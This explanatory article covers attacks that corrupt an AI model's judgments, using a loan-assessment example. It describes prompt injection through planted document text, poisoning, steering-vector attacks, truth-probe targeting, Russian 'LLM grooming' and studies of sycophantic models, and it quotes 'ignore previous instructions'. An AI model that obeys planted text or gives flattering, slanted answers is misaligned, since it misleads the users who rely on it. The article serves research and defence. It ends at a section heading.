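# Corrupting an AI Model's Judgments: Interpretability and Attacks Beyond Jailbreaks

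## What does it mean to corrupt a model's judgment instead of jailbreaking it?

Judgment corruption is an attack that makes an AI model give answers that look normal and relevant but are false, sycophantic or biased in a way the attacker chose. Sycophantic answers agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The attack matters to anyone who has a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, read documents for them and then acts on what it reports. A jailbreak, the better-known attack, is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for help with a weapon.

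Much of the research on corrupted answers changes a model's inputs and records its outputs without looking inside. Interpretability, a separate field, studies what happens in between, and its methods can read some properties of an answer from inside the model and sometimes change them. These methods need the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal others. It is much less clear how far this knowledge of a model's internals would help an attacker who can reach the target model only through ordinary documents and questions.

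Suppose an analyst at a bank uploads a construction firm's annual report and asks an AI assistant whether the firm can afford a new loan. A note near the end of the report discloses that the firm broke the terms of two existing loans in the spring. Someone at the firm who wants the loan approved has planted something in the file, perhaps text in a colour the analyst will not see, a few well-chosen paragraphs, or a chart with slightly altered pixels. Such an element is usually called a trigger, because it causes the corrupted judgment when the model processes it. The assistant reads the whole file, writes a page about revenue and the order book with correct page references, and concludes that the debts are manageable.

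In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but when someone else corrupts the model's judgment, the user is the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an assistant acting for that user, and an outside source that the assistant consults. The outside source has no authority to direct the assistant, but the assistant receives its text in the same stream as the user's. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It classes jailbreaks as "misuse enablement", where the attacker wants to get round restrictions on the system. It classes attacks that make a system perform badly at its proper job, in the attacker's favour, as "integrity violations", and notes that when a third party mounts one through planted material, the person harmed is often the user.

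The two attacks also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreaker wants the forbidden content and does not care how odd the conversation looks, while the person at the construction firm needs a particular conclusion that the analyst will believe.

A filter can search a transcript for forbidden content, but a page about a builder's debts contains none. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) separates attacks that replace the user's task from attacks that leave the task alone and corrupt the model's reasoning as it carries out the task. If the assistant stopped assessing the loan and began forwarding the bank's emails, a defence that compares its behaviour with the analyst's request could catch the change. The same defence would have nothing to catch if the assistant assessed the loan badly, because it would still be doing the task the analyst requested.

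The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later read. The paper listed "manipulated content" among the threats. A model could summarise a document wrongly on the attacker's behalf, or hide certain sources, and users might still rely on it because of its confident tone. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes a more recent parallel to the loan case, in which planted social media comments entered an assistant's long-term memory and slanted its later work. Across six small models, 97.9% of recommendations and opinions leaned the attacker's way after the attack, compared with 17.9% without it. The larger GPT-5.5 resisted better than GPT-5.4 mini when summarising emails but remained susceptible when drafting text.

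The planted instructions found on the web so far are mostly cruder. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions, of which roughly 1,500 aimed to manipulate somebody's reputation. Nearly all of the instructions ordered the model to drop its task. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%. But the search matched some 4,000 known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed a paragraph that slants an assessment without giving an order, and we can't infer much from its count about how common such paragraphs are.

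### The two conditions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, give a definition precise enough to apply. They developed it for pictures that slant a model's answers, but it carries over to any document. Call the user's question *p*, the document *x*, the model's answer *y* and the attacker's objective *z*. The attack succeeds only if two yes-or-no tests both come out as yes:

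- A(*y*, *z*) = 1: the answer meets the attacker's objective.
- B(*p*, *x*, *y*) = 1: the answer is an appropriate response to the user's question about the document.

In the loan case, *z* is "the firm looks creditworthy". An honest assessment that flags the two broken loan agreements satisfies B but not A. An advertisement for the firm that ignores the question satisfies A but not B, and the analyst will wonder what is wrong with the file. A stream of insults satisfies neither. A page that discusses revenue, cites the right page numbers and calls the debts manageable satisfies both, so it counts as judgment corruption.

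The second condition rules out most jailbreak techniques. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier methods for jailbreaking models through images push the output towards fixed harmful text, whatever the user asked. An analyst who asked about debt would reject such an answer, even though it would satisfy a jailbreaker.

B requires only that the answer be *appropriate*, which is weaker than requiring it to be true. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking another model whether the answer was relevant to the picture and addressed the question, and a false answer can easily pass that check. Whether B is met also depends on who reads the answer. A colleague who remembers the broken loan agreements would reject the page at once, but the analyst has no reason to, because he or she uploaded the report to avoid reading it.

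A also has a gap, because an answer can suit the attacker by accident. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one model gave positive answers about 18% of the time with no attack, and someone might honestly judge the construction firm creditworthy. To call an answer corrupted, we need to know what the model would have said about the clean file. Liu and colleagues include this comparison in their definition. They count an attack only if it changes the model's verdict, and their success rate covers only cases the model got right without the attack.

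Zhang and colleagues also require that a human see the altered input picture as close to the original. The equivalent for a written report is that the analyst could page through it without noticing the alteration.

### False, sycophantic and biased answers

Neither test shows what is wrong with the answer. It can go wrong in at least three ways that require different checks.

A **false** answer states something untrue. For example, the assistant tells the analyst that the firm kept to all its loan terms last year, when a note near the end of the report shows that it didn't. This is the easiest kind to catch if someone reads the note.

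A **sycophantic** answer shifts towards what the user already thinks. The analyst mentions that the bank has worked with this firm for years and that she considers it solid, and the assistant agrees, leaving out doubts it would have raised with a neutral colleague. A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, think this emphasis on factual error is too narrow. They count an answer as sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces what they call epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises and proper caveats. Under that rule, the answer to the analyst is sycophantic even if every sentence is accurate.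 Warmth alone does not count, and neither does changing an answer because of new evidence. So far, Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 examples.

Sycophancy depends on a cue from the user, so when an attacker makes a model more sycophantic, the user's own leaning determines the conclusion, not the attacker. The attack is useful if the attacker knows that the bank already likes the firm, but useless against a sceptical analyst.

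A **biased** answer can mislead by selection even when every statement in it is true. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) uses the example of asking a model whether cryptocurrency is a safe investment. Without the attack, the answer describes a volatile market and regulators' advice to be cautious. After the attacker adds accurate but one-sided passages to the material the model draws on, the answer dwells on early investors' returns, and a fact-checker would find little to correct. In the loan case, the assistant would write at length about the order book and not mention the note.

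Bias is hard to establish from one answer, because a favourable assessment may be deserved. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore measure it over many answers in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They score each answer to a controversial question as +1 if it supports the proposition, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, then average the scores, which few organisations do for their own assistants. They tested four models on 210 questions, with planted documents that were accurate but one-sided making up about 19% of the collection on a typical topic. The average moved towards the planted side for all four models.

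The boundaries between falsehood, bias and sycophancy depend on whose definitions one uses. Some researchers define sycophancy as agreement with a false claim, which makes every sycophantic answer false as well. Li and colleagues' definition overlaps more with bias. A tool built to detect falsehood may not detect bias or sycophancy.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list with information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. The numbers the layers produce are called activations, and they differ for every text, while the model's weights stay the same.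 The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers.

A list of 3,584 numbers defines a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept appears to vary. For example, Wu and Saxena turned passages that took different sides on the same topic into vectors and found the line along which those vectors spread out most. A new passage's position along that line served as a score for its stance. On 350 passages covering 50 questions, the average rank correlation between these scores and GPT-5.2's ratings was 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, not from inside the model that writes the answers, but the geometry is the same.

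A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on pairs of statements that differ in only one fact, such as which branch of the US military a man served in. With a million labelled examples, their more elaborate probe, which reads every layer, ranked a random false statement above a random true one 18% of the time in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5.6% of the time in the largest. So this kind of truth is easier to detect in larger models. But the statements concern facts such as birthplaces and political parties, which are very different from judgments such as whether a debt is manageable.

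A probe reads. A steering vector, which is a vector added to the activations while the model runs, is a way of writing. The formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer, v the steering vector, α a number that sets the strength of the push, and h′ the activation that the remaining layers receive. The common recipe for v, which Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, set out, is to run the model on texts that have some attribute and on matching texts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

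Take a toy model with two numbers per activation instead of 3,584. Say that true statements average (4, 1) and false ones (0, 3). The vector that points from true to false is v = (0, 3) − (4, 1) = (−4, 2). A probe for the same toy model could use the score 4h₁ − 2h₂ − 4, which gives +10 at the true average and −10 at the false one, with zero as the threshold. Now the model reads a true statement and its activation is h = (3, 1). The probe's score is 12 − 2 − 4 = 6, so "true". Steer with α = 0.5:

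h′ = (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−4, 2) = (1, 2)

The score is now 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, so the probe outputs "false". With a smaller push of α = 0.25, the activation would move to (2, 1.5) and the score would be 1, so the probe would still output "true".

In the example, the probe's reading changes. Whether the model's *answer* also changes depends on whether the later layers use that direction, which only an experiment can show. Side effects are likely too. Aidakhmetov and colleagues stress that nothing keeps the directions for different concepts at right angles to one another, so a push along one can also move the model along another. Someone who steers a model towards falsehood may find that it also loses fluency or gets the page numbers wrong, in which case condition B fails.

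### A copy of the weights and the running system

White-box access to a model means having its weights, which lets someone read and change its internal computation. An attacker with white-box access to the model behind the bank's assistant can do everything described in the previous paragraphs to their own copy. They can look for a truth direction, which separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, then shift the model's activations the opposite way and see how the loan assessment changes.

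An attacker cannot do this to the bank's assistant, which runs on computers the attacker does not control. The vector αv has to be added inside the model's computation, and an uploaded file cannot add it there. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about soft prompts, which are learned vectors that a researcher feeds to a model in place of words. Soft prompts steer a model very effectively, but an attacker who can submit a document to somebody else's system has no way to submit a vector.

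NIST separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can control. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model fully, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its answers. Control can cover the model itself, its training data, the queries sent to it, or resources it will read, such as web pages and files. Stealing the weights gives an attacker complete knowledge of the model and complete control of the stolen copy. Even then, the construction firm's only control over the bank's assistant is through a resource the assistant reads, the annual report.

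So the attacker has to turn a change in activations into a change in the document. Let f(x) be the activations that the model computes at some layer when it reads document x. On the copy, the attacker can set them directly to f(x) + αv. Against the bank, they need a different document x′ that still passes for the firm's annual report and whose activations f(x′) are near that point or at least lead to the same verdict. Such a document may not exist, but the attacker can use the copy to search for one, making as many attempts as their resources allow without the bank being able to observe them.

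How useful a copy is to the attacker depends on how closely it resembles the running system. If the bank uses an open model unchanged, the weights match exactly. Otherwise the attacker relies on transfer, which means that an input built on one model still works on another. NIST notes that some jailbreak inputs built on open models also work on closed ones, so it treats open weights as a feasible starting point for attacks on systems that outsiders can only query. Querying a closed model is a poor substitute for having its weights. The work NIST cites on commercial language models recovered only the width of the network and one of its components. Even with a perfect copy, the attacker does not know how the analyst will word her question, what standing instructions the bank has given the assistant, or which other files the assistant will read alongside the report.

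An attacker can also avoid the translation altogether by planting material in a developer's training data or tampering with a component that the victim will install. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that the second method can lead victims to install a jailbreak themselves. They changed 4–6% of the tokens in a shared dataset for making steering vectors. The resulting vector still did its intended job, such as making the model write in lower case, but it also made the model comply with 20–55% of harmful requests.

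## Who would want slanted answers, and would the users notice?

Like the fictional construction firm in the loan example, anyone whose bid, application or reputation an AI assistant assesses would gain from a more favourable answer. A competitor or a hostile government might gain from a less favourable one. How much they could achieve depends on how many organisations give a model outside documents and act on what it writes, and on whether the people who read the answers would notice a slanted one.

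### Where the answers go

In December 2025, the US Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) put the number of AI users at 80,000 that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by September the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and that the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok. These figures seem to count everyone who has tried the platform, so we can't infer how many people rely on it.

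Outside text can reach the models through uploaded documents and web pages. Staff had uploaded over 6.9 million documents by the time the platform had 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI expects its military version of ChatGPT to help with analysing policy documents and reviewing procurement and contracting materials, among other office work. A supplier writes part of its own procurement file, so it is in the same position as the construction firm. This version of ChatGPT handles only unclassified work, but according to an article on the website of JTNC, a US military networking centre, the department's priorities for AI also include intelligence and warfighting.

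Public statements contain much less about how anyone checks the answers. The same article warned that the outputs are not always accurate and noted that the department's announcement about ChatGPT did not address factual errors. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* describes Pentagon officials boasting that they use AI to produce reports for Congress. In June 2026 the Department of War moved its policy search tool onto GenAI.mil, so employees checking an answer against the department's rules may now look up those rules through the same models. Checking seems to fall to whoever asked the question, who probably asked to save time. When an AI judge (a language model that scores or ranks items) makes the decision, there may be no person reading its output.

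NIST's official US classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts judgment corruption as an integrity violation, alongside cruder attacks that make an assistant carry out a different task. Vassilev and colleagues note that integrity attacks through planted material often change a model's behaviour in ways the user may not notice, for example by making it recommend fraudulent products. They cite one line of research in which a single poisoned document in a collection was enough to serve several of an attacker's aims.

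### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The clearest public evidence that somebody is trying to slant chatbots concerns Russia. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a network called Pravda, which runs about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main audience was probably AI models and not people, and the practice became known as "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, then tested popular chatbots and found that 33% of their answers repeated the network's narratives, Meduza (2025) reported.

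Later investigations also found Russian claims in AI models' answers, at very different rates. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power plants.

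The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, which studies online disinformation, picked topics that mainstream news had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The margin of error on each figure is about 8 percentage points, so the difference between the models is not meaningful. GDI's explanation is that a model searching the web on such a topic finds only the sites that cover it, and some of those exist to spread the claims.

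None of these rates measures how often an ordinary user receives propaganda, because the investigators chose questions where they expected to find it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) come closer in *LLM grooming, measured*. They collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, but in only 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, so they attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The lack of a rise is evidence against a burst of new articles aimed at the vote, but it is weaker evidence against grooming in general, because a campaign that had run steadily for years might not have caused a rise.

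A citation is also weaker evidence than a repeated falsehood. Reporters Without Borders found that most of the chatbots it tested give users access to Russian state media under EU sanctions (The Insider, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026). But GDI points out that a model can reasonably cite a sanctioned site if it names the source and puts the claim in context.

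The attempts are real, and some answers do repeat Russian claims. It is much less certain that the mass of published articles is the reason, and none of these investigations measured whether readers changed their minds. Publishing articles also requires no knowledge of a model's internals. The investigators could find the false claims because they knew in advance which ones to look for, but an organisation worried about an unknown attacker would not know this.

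### When experts get wrong advice

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow automated advice that they would have rejected on their own. Doctors are a good test because they are trained to spot mistakes and, according to NEJM Clinician, increasingly use language models for diagnoses.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group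 each participant was in.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the results include some who did not.

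Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the harm fell entirely on those three, the loss there was about 28 points, twice the average. That is a large effect on people who had just taken a course in judging AI output. But the trial was small, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor with a real patient would receive new test results and could ask colleagues.

Patients have even less information for judging an answer. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people medical answers from doctors, from an accurate AI model and from an inaccurate one, without revealing the source. Digital Health Insights reported that participants preferred the AI answers to the doctors' even when the AI was wrong.

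### Biased and flattering advice

The doctors' advice contained errors that could be caught with a textbook. Opinions are harder to check, and a model can shift those too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

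In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested decisions as well as opinions. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and gave each a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version.

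Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as security or fairness. The biased loan assessment also changes what is emphasised.

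About 54% of the participants with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them from being swayed. That finding is tentative because only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias, too few to reveal a modest benefit. The comparison was also not randomised, and the people the chatbot pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed somewhat less in parts of the experiment, but the evidence was weak.

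The model in these experiments pushed people towards somebody else's view, whereas a sycophantic model pushes them further towards their own, and they seem to like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be wrong.

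Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either justified (the sycophantic version) or unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

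Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used, so such remarks would not help anyone identify the sycophantic one. Participants trusted an answer less when the researchers attributed it to an AI instead of a person, but it influenced their judgment just as strongly.

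The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Participants may therefore have preferred the sycophantic version partly because they disliked being told off. Answers about a personal quarrel also can't be checked against an answer key. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) instead used a writing task to compare 50 people who worked with standard ChatGPT and 50 who worked with a version built to be sycophantic. It measured trust by what they did as well as what they reported. The loan assessment can only partly be checked, since the note about the broken terms is a fact but "manageable" is a judgment.

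### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, and people noticed. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

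OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's own checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. It also suspected that users' approval was part of the cause, because the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

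The episode is a useful test of how people discover a broad change, although it was not an attack. The change affected ordinary conversations across ChatGPT, and it was sudden and large enough for people to recognise. Even so, OpenAI saw it clearly only after the full release. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update. OpenAI had not withdrawn that version for sycophancy, yet they still found sycophancy to be widespread across the 11 models. Users may notice a sudden increase in sycophancy more readily than a consistently high level.

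An attacker who slants only the answers about one construction firm avoids most of this exposure. The bank's other assessments would look normal, and the few analysts who handled the firm's file would have few assessments to compare.

### How many cases it takes to detect a shift

Even if no reader notices anything odd, an organisation could still check its records for a change in an assistant's recommendations. Suppose the bank's assistant used to recommend approval for 50% of loans, and the bank wants to know whether something has pushed that rate up. It can compare cases from before and after the suspected change, but the approval rate in each group will vary by chance.

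Researchers usually set two limits on the errors they will accept. A significance level of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the rate has changed by the stated amount, the test will detect it 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%. Fisher and colleagues used these same limits to decide how many people to recruit. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

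n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups, and the bottom of the fraction is the square of the difference. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases in each group. For a rise from 50% to 70%, it gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90.

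| Approval rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

Because the formula squares the difference, a shift half as large needs roughly four times as many cases. A bank that assesses 20 loans a week would collect 90 cases in about a month, but it would need a year and a half to collect 1,560. Even if the bank already knew its old approval rate precisely from years of records, it would need about 780 new cases to detect the 5-point rise. During that time the economy might improve, or the bank might attract better borrowers, and either could raise the approval rate without an attack.

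Those figures assume that the shift affects every case equally. If the trigger appears in only 1% of the files and raises their approval rate from 50% to 90%, the bank's overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, to 50.4%. The bank would need about 245,000 cases in each group to detect that rise. If the bank knew, as the attacker does, which files contain the trigger, about 17 in each group would be enough, although the formula is rough for such small numbers.

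The bank could split its records by industry or region and test each part separately, but it would then face more false alarms. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, it would get one false alarm on average even if nobody had tampered with anything. Stricter tests would reduce false alarms but need more cases. It would be better to run the same file with and without a suspect element, which removes the differences between borrowers, but the bank must first suspect something.

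All of this measures whether the assistant's recommendations have changed, but not whether they are right. The researchers in the medical trial could count errors because they had written the cases and had an expert marking scheme. The bank has no such scheme for judging whether a builder's debts are manageable. It will find out only when the firm repays the loan or defaults, perhaps years later, and a single default might be bad luck.

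## Does a model represent what is true in a way that could be targeted?

The bank's records contain only what its assistant wrote, but an attacker with a copy of the model can also study the activations behind each answer. If those activations separate true statements from false ones along a single line, the attacker could search for a document that moves "the firm can afford the loan" towards the true end. Researchers have found such lines for simple facts, but the lines are much less reliable for claims that take several steps to check, for odd wording and in long conversations. It is also doubtful that they show what a model believes.

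### How to find a truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow what has become the standard recipe. They took 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. At each layer they recorded the activation at the final full stop, where the model has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the sentences and kept the rest for testing. The probe is

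p = σ(w·h)

where h is the activation minus the average of all the training activations, and w is a list of 4,096 learned numbers. The product w·h is the probe's score, a weighted sum as in the toy model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that score into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the statement is true. The vector w is the truth direction.

A simple way to choose w is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the toy model, this gives w = (4, −2) and the same scores as before, 6 for the true statement and −4 after the stronger push. The function σ turns these scores into probabilities of 0.998 and 0.02.

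With 4,096 adjustable numbers and only 1,116 training sentences, a probe could in principle match the training labels even if they were assigned at random. Results on sentences it has not seen, preferably about other topics, are therefore more informative. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

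Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that the direction comes from the model, not the probe. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on unseen statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on the probe type.

Burns and colleagues started this line of research in 2022 with a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements from their negations. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements, and Marks and Tegmark found that simple linear probes trained on one dataset worked well on others. Marks and Tegmark also moved activations along the direction and made models more likely to call a false statement true, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) recount in *Truth-value judgment in language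 models*. This was the most encouraging early result for an attacker because it suggested that models use the direction when they judge statements.

Models may develop such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data with that pattern. It learned to separate true statements from false ones because doing so helped it predict text. If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, the surrounding text should affect whether they represent a statement as true.

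### Negation, counting and instructions

The early probes had trouble with negation. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

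Bao and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A probe can beat chance without being very accurate, but the trend suggests that more capable models treat positive and negated sentences more alike.

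How well a truth probe handles negation also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward, probes trained on positive sentences about cities were nearly perfect on other positive sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they systematically called true statements false and false ones true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The model seems to have two directions related to truth, a general one that separates true from false whatever the wording and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general one explained more.

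Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated sentences instead of reusing old ones, and the new probes separated true from false as well as before. These findings are compatible because the model can distinguish true negated sentences from false ones, even though a direction derived from positive sentences may point the wrong way for them. An attacker who used such a direction at an early layer to make the firm look sound might push "the firm did not break its loan terms" towards false.

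Claims that take several steps to check are a bigger problem for the attacker. Poulis and colleagues tested statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The difficulty started at three cities. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Whether a firm can afford a loan depends on several figures and on the terms of its existing debts, so it is more like the lists and sums than like the location of Paris. There may be no single direction for it, at least in models with up to 9 billion parameters, the largest size that Poulis and colleagues tested.

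Instructions also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple city facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the one for the same sentences alone. But differently worded instructions gave similar directions, and adding instructions made some probes more general. With instructions, probes trained only on one-step sums sorted the city facts perfectly at layer 25. This somewhat helps an attacker who does not know how the analyst will phrase her question, though all of these instructions asked about correctness and her question may not.

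### Unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues tested whether models separate true statements from false ones by meaning or by resemblance to their training text. They took statements from four standard datasets and changed the wording but not the facts, by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They used the probability the model assigned to each version to measure how unfamiliar it was. Then they trained new probes on every version, over 2,000 probes in all, so that a poor result would reflect the model's activations rather than a probe's lack of training on that kind of wording.

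The probes did worse as the wording became less familiar. For Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC on simple true-or-false statements started at 0.96 or higher and then declined. The decline was roughly four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and just as steep on the exam questions that the model normally answers correctly. The probes held up better on some subjects, including marketing and sociology, and school history was among the weakest. When Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether the simple statements were true, its answers deteriorated even faster than the probes did.

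The probes for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model that Haller and colleagues tested, deteriorated fastest, while those for the small Gemma 3 4B hardly deteriorated. Bao and colleagues' results might suggest instead that larger models would do better here.

None of this gives the attacker much control. Bad spelling blurs the model's distinction between true and false statements, which makes it less reliable in general, but the construction firm needs the model to treat one particular falsehood as true. The alterations were also artificial, and an analyst would notice an annual report written in the style of Yoda's speech.

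### The text before a statement

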